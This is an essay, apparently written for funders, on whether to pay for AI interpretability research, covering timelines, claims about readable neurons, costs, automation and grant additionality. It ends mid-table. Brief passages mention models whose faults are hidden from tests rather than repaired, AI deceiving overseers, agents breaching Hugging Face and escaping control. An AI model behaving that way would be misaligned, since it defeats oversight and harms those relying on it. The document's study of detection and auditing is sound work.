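A funder who thinks today's interpretability tools add little to cheaper methods might still fund the research in the hope of better tools. Those tools would have to arrive before companies build systems dangerous enough to need them. This bet is hard to judge because progress in AI brings those systems closer but also produces models that can do more of the research.

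### How much time there may be

In April 2025, Amodei forecast that reliable scans would arrive within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. By these estimates, reliable scans could come three to nine years too late. He still thought the work was worthwhile, because each advance short of the full goal would help developers find more problems.

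Anthropic has set an earlier goal, which is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company can set a goal to motivate its staff without thinking it will probably succeed. It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because nobody has a full list of any model's problems. Published tests don't suggest that the field is close. When AI agents tried to predict the causes of a model's odd behaviour, none of the three tools they used for reading activations helped them predict better than they did with the transcript alone.

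AI has been advancing quickly. In November 2026, *AI #193*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quoted a warning from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The warning said Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Later that month, *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Both fit the early end of Amodei's range for powerful AI better than a date in the 2030s, but neither measures danger. Companies list risks in an S-1 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a proof is evidence of mathematical skill, not of a wish or ability to escape control.

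Forecasts about interpretability have a poor record. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how the field received tens of millions of dollars after researchers found readable features in a simplified 512-neuron model in 2023. Within two years, many of the same methods had failed on real language models, and different teams had produced different maps of the same model. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. Amodei made his forecast a month after Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so well-informed people were drawing very different conclusions that spring.

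### Cammarata's case for studying neurons directly

The most hopeful recent evidence comes from Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped establish the gloomier view while at OpenAI. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, argues that most neurons in modern models are readable as they are. If he is right, researchers can skip training a second network, such as an SAE, to untangle the first. That would save money and remove a source of error.

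Cammarata's argument begins with a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and others described it as mixing unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he noticed the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

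Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that had introduced the idea of superposition. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to retrieve. He found no later neuron that retrieves it, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

Researchers once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network. Cammarata retrained it with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If lack of space forced networks to pack unrelated concepts together, those neurons would have been hard to interpret. These experiments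 are his best evidence because he changed the network and observed the result, but language models may be different.

For language models, Cammarata relies more on examples. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this spread to related inputs *recursive generalisation*. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

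In extracts that thezvi reprints, Cammarata argues from these cases that networks learn almost entirely by grouping similar things, so nothing prevents ordinary scientific study of their neurons. He says such study goes better with modern tools than most people expect, and gets easier as it proceeds because each explained neuron constrains the explanation of its neighbours, as in a crossword. He also suggests, though he calls this highly speculative, that such study might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term.

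The crossword comparison matters most to a funder because, if explanations do make further explanations easier, progress could speed up sharply. The slow results of 2023–2025 would then be a poor guide to the next few years.

### What 1.7%, 70% and 90% measure

Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counts *neuron poles*. In recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each side is called a pole. A pole has one main job if its strong responses have something in common, even if it responds weakly to related things. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. From preliminary checks, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

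Many readers compared this with the result of a project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to the Hindustan Times, he has since gone back to that model with modern AI tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

| Estimate | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons for which a short AI-written explanation captured over half of the variation in activity |
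| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Sampled neurons that seemed to have one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles that seemed to have one main job |

The 2023 test was much stricter. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a neuron passed only if a short explanation by GPT-4 captured more than 50% of the variance in its activity, and 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons did. A neuron can fail that test and still have one main meaning. If strong responses to the *Titanic* account for 40% of a neuron's variance and weak responses to other things account for the rest, the explanation "the *Titanic*" captures at most 40%. The neuron fails the 2023 test but passes the 2026 one, even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

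The AI tools also improved between 2023 and 2026, so some of the rise from 1.7% to 70% is probably real progress. To find out how much, someone would have to run the old test with the new tools. Chance in choosing the 500 neurons would usually move the result by only about four percentage points either way.

The difference between 70% and 90% is also hard to interpret, because both the model and the unit being counted changed. If 90% of poles are readable, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons are readable at both poles. Some of those neurons would still mean one thing when their activation is positive and another when it is negative.

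The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how broad the categories are. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if the category is species. A determined reader can find a common thread in almost any list, so a proposed meaning should be tested by whether it predicts the neuron's response to inputs the reader hasn't seen.

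Cammarata acknowledges most of this. He says the share depends on how many weak responses are included and on what counts as a single thing. His critics are partly disputing a number that he never treated as precise, and that he says he kept in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it. He cares more about whether the things that share a neuron are related.

### Why many interpretability researchers were less impressed

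Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability. One thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose, and several of the example neurons still seemed to him to have more than one.

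Nanda's more important objection is that neurons can do things together that they don't do alone. A neuron for pointed objects is harmless by itself, but it could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and real computations can involve far more than two neurons. Most of these combinations presumably do nothing of interest, but researchers can't tell which ones matter from a list of what each neuron means.

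Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical safety research, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, just as a person can know what most words in a language mean without being able to follow a conversation in it.

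Goodfire has a commercial interest in persuading customers that models are readable, and the essay was informal and had not been peer reviewed. These were reasons to wait for more detailed evidence, some of which appeared within six weeks.

### Evidence since the essay

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The five researchers, including Cammarata, are all at Goodfire, so this is a fuller test by the same group, not an independent replication.

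In the first test, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This partly answers the complaint that Cammarata paid too little attention to weak activations, since the model apparently doesn't depend on them much. But an average over ordinary text could still hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

Next, AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because anyone who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a random one. A harder test would include passages about Utah. One Colorado neuron in the study also has a rare second role involving tornadoes, which a short description could easily leave out.

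The simulation test was more demanding. Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's strong activity with values that a judge model had guessed from the description, they repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of replacement could repair. That is impressive for a description in plain English, but the descriptions still missed about a quarter of what the neurons were doing, even where the neurons were easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

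More independent support comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

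This agrees with Cammarata's general view but doesn't replicate his 90% figure, because a neuron could still mean different things on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Even if every neuron is readable, an investigator may have to read many of them to explain one answer.

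### From naming neurons to predicting behaviour

Funders who care about safety need more than descriptions of individual neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what texts Goodfire had used, because people originally hoped interpretability would help them anticipate behaviour in untested situations. The post suggests trying the descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense, strings known to make models malfunction, developers' instructions to their models, and patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes, as a minimum standard, that people should learn more from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

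SAEs and similar tools fell short of this standard when AI agents used them to predict a model's behaviour. Nobody appears to have published the same test with neuron descriptions. Such a test would be cheap to run and much more informative than another estimate of what share of neurons have a single meaning.

The best evidence on usefulness comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text, with no further training. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, though only in models that researchers had altered for the purpose.

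So far, readable neurons are a low-effort alternative to the probe when there are no labelled examples, but they haven't replaced it. Even a complete map of the neurons would cover only part of a model, because it wouldn't explain the attention heads that move information around the text. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need several tools, including a separate one for those heads.

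### What larger models cost

Researchers who don't work with neurons directly have to pay for a replacement, such as a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network that stands in for many of a model's internal computations, so that researchers can trace a circuit through its features. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Barez and colleagues report that a transcoder for a nine-billion-parameter model takes thousands of GPU-hours, which might cost around $15,000.

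The number of weights in the transcoder grows faster than the size of the model. Each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, so a model with *L* layers has *L*(*L* + 1)/2 pairs of read and write layers, and doubling the layers roughly quadruples the pairs. If each layer has *F* features and its activations have *d* dimensions, the transcoder needs *F* × *d* × *L*(*L* + 1)/2 output weights. In a hypothetical example with 40 layers, 4,000 dimensions and 16,000 features per layer, it needs about 52 billion, several times the size of a nine-billion-parameter model. Doubling *L*, *d* and *F* makes the model about eight times as large and the transcoder about sixteen times as large.

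If training cost grew in proportion to the transcoder's size, extending the $15,000 example to a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $8 million. This estimate is rough because larger models may need many more features than the formula assumes, and it excludes the cost of running the model and storing its activations. AI companies haven't published what their own attempts cost.

Analysing neurons avoids the expense of training a transcoder, but a person or a model still has to describe each one. We assume this costs $1 per neuron, based on the cost of having an AI agent investigate one odd behaviour. Describing all of GPT-2 XL's neurons would then cost about $307,000, and describing ten million neurons would cost $10 million. Other kinds of analysis may scale better with model size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports that matching the neurons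 of two models with about 100 million parameters takes half an hour, while matching two with about 30 billion takes 24 hours, which is 48 times as long for models 300 times as large.

Computing costs are large for a university but small for a leading AI company. They probably won't prevent companies from mapping their best models, though they could prevent outsiders from checking the maps.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

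Cammarata's programme depends on automation, because no group of people could study millions of neurons by hand. Agents already do much of the work in the Goodfire study, running experiments on neurons and writing the descriptions. Balsam has discussed a machine-learning research agent that costs $1,000 a month. A safety researcher's salary of $350,000 a year would pay for 29 of these agents, but they may not produce 29 times as many true findings, or even as many as one good researcher.

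In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. Such repairs don't necessarily explain the fault, so automation could compete with interpretability for funding as well as help it. If agents can reduce bad behaviour by trying many changes to training and keeping those that work, developers have less need to know what the fault was. But some of those changes may only hide the fault from the test, and an account of what changed inside the model would help people tell whether the fault was repaired or hidden.

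Human checking may be the hardest part to automate. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was originally 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, and nobody had to trust Claude's judgement because the computer could check the result. Explanations of neural networks have no such guarantee. The simulation test in the Goodfire study is a partial substitute, but it uses a language model to do the simulating, and a description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text can still fail on an important input.

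Using AI to look for deception in AI is also circular. If the agents that write the explanations come from the same family as the model under study, they could share its blind spots. People can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of explanations and by planting faults to see whether the agents find them. Both take time, and more explanations require more checking unless people check a smaller share.

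### Spend now or save

Automated research may become cheap, which is a reason for funders to save money now and buy far more research later. But it is also a reason to spend now, because early tools and tests will determine whether the automated work is any good.

The case for saving depends on how much of the cost is human checking. In the next table, automation makes everything except human checking ten times cheaper. If checking is a share *h* of today's cost, the same research later costs *c* = *h* + (1 − *h*)/10 of today's price. But research that would be in time if done today has a probability *p* of coming too late if it is delayed. A saved dollar is therefore expected to buy (1 − *p*)/*c* times as much useful research as a dollar spent today, so saving is better only if *p* is below 1 − *c*.

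| Human checking as a share of today's cost | Later cost of the same research | Research per dollar, compared with today | Highest chance of being too late at which saving still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 5.3 times | 81% |
| 20% | 28% | 3.6 times | 72% |
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 times | 45% |

On these figures, saving looks good even to someone who fears a short deadline. Making the automated part cheaper has little effect on this when checking is expensive. If checking is half of today's cost, a saved dollar can buy at most twice as much research as a dollar spent today, however cheap the agents become.

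But the table leaves out the effect of early research on later research. If one unit of research costs $1 million today, then under the middle row's assumptions a funder with $10 million can buy 10 units now or about 36 later. If others later spend $100 million on automated interpretability, they will buy about 357 units. Spending now is better if it makes the others' research at least 7% more productive, even if there is no risk that later research will come too late. A good set of test cases, or an early warning that a popular method doesn't work, could plausibly do that, but another SAE with slightly lower error probably wouldn't.

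Savers also assume they will be able to buy what they need. The period in which agents are good enough to do the research but not yet dangerous may be short, and AI companies may want most of the computing power for their own projects during that time. A foundation's savings would not guarantee it access to that computing power or to the models it most wanted to study.

People who want to fund interpretability now assume that today's work will still be useful for later models. Some evidence supports this. Shone and Dunlap found that further training on a narrow task reuses functions that neurons already had, so a map of the original model should remain partly valid. But the map may be of little use if a company changes the basic design of its models.

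The 2023 project illustrates the risk of paying for work that will soon be much cheaper. A funder who had paid people to label GPT-2 XL's neurons by hand that year would have spent a lot of money on descriptions that AI tools can now write better. But the V-shape explanation came from someone who had spent years working with the network, not from money or better agents alone. That experience takes time to build, and so does a set of test faults whose causes people have independently established. A funder who expects automated research within a few years has good reason to pay for both now and leave labelling individual neurons until later.

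## Do extra grants produce extra research?

Funders who decide to spend now also have to work out whether their money would add to interpretability research or replace money that others would have spent. AI companies and investors already pay for most of the field. If they would also have paid for the work a foundation supports, the foundation's grant adds very little research, however good the results are.

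### Where the displaced money goes

If each granted dollar leads other funders to withdraw 50 cents, the field gains only 50 cents and the return on the grant is half what it seemed. If each dollar instead attracts another 50 cents, the return rises by half. Both results hold only if the other funders' money would do nothing for safety elsewhere, which isn't always true. A company that shrinks its interpretability team because universities are doing the work might spend the savings on evaluations, which could also improve safety, or on advertising, which would not.

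Suppose a dollar of interpretability research prevents one unit of harm and a dollar of evaluations prevents 0.8.

| How other funders respond to a $1 grant | Extra interpretability research | Net harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| They change nothing | $1.00 | 1.0 |
| They withdraw 50 cents and spend it outside safety | $0.50 | 0.5 |
| They withdraw 50 cents and spend it on evaluations | $0.50 | 0.9 |
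| They add 50 cents from outside safety | $1.50 | 1.5 |
| They add 50 cents taken from evaluations | $1.50 | 1.1 |

A $1 evaluations grant that displaced no other funding would prevent 0.8 units. That is more than the interpretability grant would prevent if the money it displaces leaves safety altogether, but not if that money goes to evaluations. A funder therefore needs to know both how much money a grant displaces and where that money goes.

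Nobody appears to have measured how much extra interpretability research grants produce. A first step would be to follow up applicants who narrowly missed a grant. The UK's Alignment Project, for example, turned down 41 of its shortlisted proposals. If 20 of them went ahead with money from elsewhere, perhaps half of the funded projects would also have gone ahead without their grants. The true share could be higher, because the strongest proposals are the easiest to fund. Some projects would also have gone ahead later or on a smaller scale without a grant, and bringing research forward by two years may be worth a lot if dangerous systems arrive soon.

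The Alignment Project may also have attracted other funding. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or 37 pence for each pound of the first £15 million. But OpenAI might otherwise have given the money to other safety research, and only part of it will go to interpretability.

### A dispute over why companies pay

A short online essay in 2024 compared interpretability with the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. A friend had explained this spending to the essayist by pointing out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The essayist suspected that interpretability had grown for a similar reason, since AI companies could use a partial view of a model's internals to find inefficiencies and build more powerful models.

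The essay was a warning to researchers choosing careers, and its author worried more about speeding up dangerous AI than about wasted grants. But its reasoning also suggests that philanthropic money should go instead to work that no company has a reason to fund.

Commenters first disputed the history. One wrote that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles and a similar amount went on spacecraft, which are of little use for delivering warheads. Another thought the main purpose had been to impress neutral countries. That reply weakens the comparison with weapons but leaves the case against grants intact, because a company that funds research for prestige may be just as willing to pay as one that funds it for profit.

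One commenter was "quite skeptical" that mechanistic interpretability got much more funding because it was directly a good commercial bet. The commenter guessed, from personal experience and without giving figures, that less than half of the companies' safety staff who focus on catastrophic risk were funded for direct commercial reasons. Another sceptic didn't think anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major improvement in AI capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In this sceptic's view, researchers like the subject because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, and company leaders find it more appealing than philosophy but much less appealing than training models on human ratings.

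A third commenter argued that the main commercial benefit was trained engineers. Newcomers who study a model's internals learn skills that companies also need to build models, so interpretability internships fit easily into the companies' hiring. The first sceptic found this plausible for junior posts at Anthropic but doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind hired interpretability researchers hoping to move them to product work. People with engineering experience may also prefer interpretability, in which case most of the field's engineers had their skills before they joined.

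In a later online discussion, someone made a rough check by comparing citations of AI companies' recent interpretability papers with an outside rating of the companies' safety practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, which was well ahead of everyone else. If interpretability were mainly a way to make money, the other companies that sell models should want it too. The ranking is only mild evidence that concern about safety drives the spending, because it could also reflect which companies do and publish the most research of any kind.

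Even knowing why a company funds interpretability research wouldn't settle how much a grant adds. A company motivated by safety might cut its spending when a foundation funds the work, because the work is getting done. If the motive is profit, the company might ignore the foundation, but the grant would still be wasted if it duplicated the company's research. A funder learns more by asking whether anyone else would do the particular project.

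### What investors have bought since

Goodfire had raised only its first $7 million when the commenters were arguing. It has since raised $200 million more, so the view that interpretability is a poor commercial bet is harder to defend. But the sceptics were mostly discussing the AI companies' own teams, and they may still be right about those.

Investors have been fairly open about what they expect to sell. When it announced its first funding round, Goodfire said its tools could reduce expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting, and a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners expected them to become a basic part of AI development. Glein, Tu and Sirenko's explanation of why the venture firm DFJ Growth invested mentions the Alzheimer's markers and cheaper, more precise tuning of models for financial services. Goodfire also reports halving the rate at which a language model made things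 up.

Grants for this kind of work probably add little. A foundation that paid for a better debugging tool in 2026 would be competing with a company that has far more money and customers waiting. The same may be true of some basic research. Goodfire funded and published Nick Cammarata's work on readable neurons, though it isn't a product. Sam Altman was particularly interested in that work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. His interest suggests that demand extends beyond simple probes.

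Venture investors are betting on future sales and could stop funding a company if the sales don't come. A foundation that withdrew from basic research because Goodfire was paying for it would be relying on Goodfire's investors to continue funding the company.

Political pressure can also make companies pay. ITPro reports that OpenAI made agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors after its agents breached Hugging Face, and that OpenAI linked these agreements to its promises under the White House accord on AI. If public pressure produced some of this spending, a grant to an advocacy group might lead to more interpretability research than a grant to a laboratory. That is speculative, since OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years.

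### Work that companies may neglect or keep private

Customers pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but they have much less reason to pay for a study of whether a popular interpretability method fails, or for a set of test faults that every laboratory can use. One participant in the 2024 exchange argued more generally that the more closely an organisation follows its incentives, the more it should neglect work whose benefits are spread thinly over many people. Another replied that successful companies often make investments that take years to pay off. Both can be right, because a company willing to wait years for a return still prefers benefits it can keep for itself.

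Companies sometimes publish results that make their own methods look bad. Google DeepMind's team needed no grant to report that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than simple probes. But outsiders can't know which other results a company has withheld.

Under one of the agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026, Goodfire will get deep access to internal training signals, according to IT之家, but will publish only some of what it finds. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi wrote that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. A foundation has no reason to pay for the research if it is contract work.

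The other assessors are less free to publish than the word "independent" suggests. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

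Altman had promised in September that assessors would have the same kind of access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the programme as a retreat from the promise. They are in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support much of their complaint. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

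There is a good case for paying independent researchers to check AI companies' claims. Grants can keep these researchers off a company's payroll, but can't make the company give them access to its models. Without that access, they can test a method on an open model such as Qwen or Gemma but can't check what Anthropic says it found inside Claude.

### Trained people, access and computing power

A field can use more money productively only if the money reaches people who can do good work. Goodfire's growth illustrates the difficulty. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and Glein and colleagues list other recruits from DeepMind, OpenAI, Stanford, Harvard and Apollo Research. These hires strengthen the company, but when Goodfire hires someone who was already doing interpretability elsewhere, the field gains only the difference between what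 that person achieves in the two jobs.

If spending on researchers' salaries grows by 20% in a year while the number of researchers grows by 5%, hiring the new people at the old salaries accounts for only a quarter of the extra money. The rest goes to higher pay, which may eventually attract more people but adds little research that year.

Newcomers seem to be plentiful. One participant in the 2024 exchange thought so because the training also leads to well-paid engineering jobs, and nearly all the final projects on one 2023 safety course were on interpretability. Experienced supervisors are probably scarcer. Neel Nanda takes on trainees through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. If Google, his employer, lets him do this in working hours, a foundation that pays the trainees' living costs also gets supervision that Google pays for. That would be a very good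 return on a small grant, but the arrangement can't grow indefinitely. If one supervisor can handle eight trainees, 100 more stipends would require 13 more supervisors.

The Alignment Project's figures give a rough idea of how much more a funder could spend on projects that reviewers take seriously. The 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out are a better guide to the shortage of money than the low acceptance rate, because most applications failed at the first stage. Funding all 41 at the average grant of about £450,000 would have cost some £18 million. If a quarter concerned interpretability, their share would be £4.6 million, or about $6 million.

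That would be a useful addition to a field that spends perhaps $100 million a year, but it would come nowhere near doubling that spending. It is a one-off sum, some of the 41 may have deserved rejection, and the guess of a quarter could easily be wrong. A larger fund might also attract better applicants, since people seldom write proposals for money that isn't on offer. Training programmes' acceptance rates are even harder to interpret. Low rates can show that many people want to do the work, but a programme may turn good applicants away because it lacks supervisors, and more money for stipends wouldn't help those people.

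AI companies decide who gets access to their best models and for how long. thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or two years of full-time work, and that Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. Doubling Apollo's grants wouldn't double its access unless OpenAI agreed. A funder with influence over companies or governments might achieve more by negotiating better access than by paying for extra staff, who would have to work on open models.

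Money does buy computing power, but whether a shortage of computing power matters depends on the size of the model being studied. The foundation grant to David Bau's group at Northeastern University, about $281,000 a year, could pay for 18 cross-layer transcoders a year on a nine-billion-parameter model, at roughly $15,000 each, with nothing left for salaries. One transcoder for a trillion-parameter model would take 28 years of the same grant, based on an even rougher estimate of $8 million. Most university projects therefore need better-paid engineers and supervisors more urgently than hardware, and the few that want to study the largest models need a different kind of funder or an industry partner.

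### Could interpretability researchers do something else?

Funding interpretability takes less away from other safety work if the people who do it well would be worse at that other work. In the discussion of Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 essay against interpretability, one participant argued that money for safety was scarce, so funders should compare an hour of interpretability with an hour of something else. Another answered that research effort isn't interchangeable. Interpretability has quick feedback and established methods, and people seldom do good work on a problem that bores them or where they never seem to make progress.

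The second participant thought funders should find the problems that matter most and make those easier to get excited about, rather than favour easy subjects. This is sensible advice, but following it takes time. Others in the discussion debated whether someone who could do theoretical AI safety work well should choose it over interpretability. One participant thought this was a false choice, because the best theory would come from people who also run experiments.

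Some evidence suggests that researchers can switch fields. Nanda doubts that he would do nearly as well in another field, but his team's shutdown study needed no interpretability tools. Interpretability is also said to train good engineers, whom evaluations and AI control need too. But engineers who leave interpretability may instead build commercial models, and safety research would then lose them.

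The effect of an extra grant depends heavily on whether a field is short of money or researchers. Suppose an interpretability researcher prevents 10 units of harm a year and would prevent 6 after switching to AI control, where a typical researcher prevents 12. If control has capable applicants waiting for a salary, a funder should pay one of them and gain 12 units, however poorly the interpretability researcher would do there. If control has money but nobody left to hire, moving the interpretability researcher there would gain 6 units and lose 10. If the researcher were equally likely to leave safety instead of switching, the expected gain would fall to 3.

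The argument that people can't switch is a good reason not to push experienced interpretability researchers into other programmes. It is a much weaker reason to give interpretability more money, unless the competing programmes have also run out of people to hire. It also doesn't apply strongly to newcomers, who haven't yet spent years learning one set of methods. A funder who thinks too many people do interpretability could leave the existing teams alone and pay for more training places and supervisors in evaluations or AI control.

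## What results would show a good or a bad return?

A result is strong evidence that a research programme is useful if useful programmes are much more likely to produce it than useless ones. Suppose a programme has a 50% chance of being useful. If 90% of useful programmes and 80% of useless ones publish well-cited papers, publishing them raises that chance only to 53%. If 30% of useful programmes find a serious flaw that other methods missed, and 3% of useless ones appear to, appearing to find one raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

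Failing to find such a flaw is much weaker evidence. It lowers the chance that a programme is useful only to 42%, because most programmes that are useful don't find one either. A funder therefore needs easy tests to rule out bad programmes as well as hard tests to justify expanding good ones.

The main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. papers and citations
2. better scores on interpretability's own metrics
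3. correct predictions of a model's behaviour on new inputs
4. a gain over the best baseline at equal cost
5. the discovery of a real, unplanted flaw that other methods missed
6. a changed training or release decision that reduced harm.

### Papers, citations and benchmark scores

Citations can grow without anyone learning to make a model safer. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), most citations of interpretability papers don't credit them with any change to how people train, design or evaluate models. Even at a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, reviewers marked 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough.

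Peer review doesn't guarantee that a finding is correct. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) notes that two explanations of how small networks combine group elements, from 2023 and 2024, both passed peer review even though they contradicted each other. Published work has failed as an investment if, after several years, others can't reproduce it and nobody outside the field has used it.

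Some benchmark scores measure very little. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests in SAEBench, the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On some settings of two tests, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. On one setting, the average score was 0.094, but two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs three times each from different random starting points. On several tests, a different design scored highest each time, so a team could report steady progress that was mostly luck.

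Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for feature readability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data, all four designs did about equally well on the usual score, explaining about 71% of the variation in the activations, but one recovered 43% of the true features and the others less than 10%.

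Other interpretability methods share this problem with SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Probes and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A higher score should count as a failure if a partly random version of the method matches it, or if the gain disappears in repeat tests with new random seeds.

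### Is the explanation right?

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on new inputs is a better test of understanding than producing readable descriptions, but only if rival explanations predict different behaviour on those inputs.

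*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a translation model. Spanish usually marks a doctor's gender and English doesn't, so a model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Both explanations fit all of the training data, and more sentences about male doctors wouldn't distinguish them. A sentence about a female doctor would, because only a "doctor" neuron should respond to it.

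Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They assessed four families of methods and found that none met all three standards. They rated probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive, and they rated SAEs as not reproducible. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that researchers should state exactly what they are estimating, which interventions they used and which rival explanations their evidence does not rule out.

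Barez and colleagues offer a more detailed standard with five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
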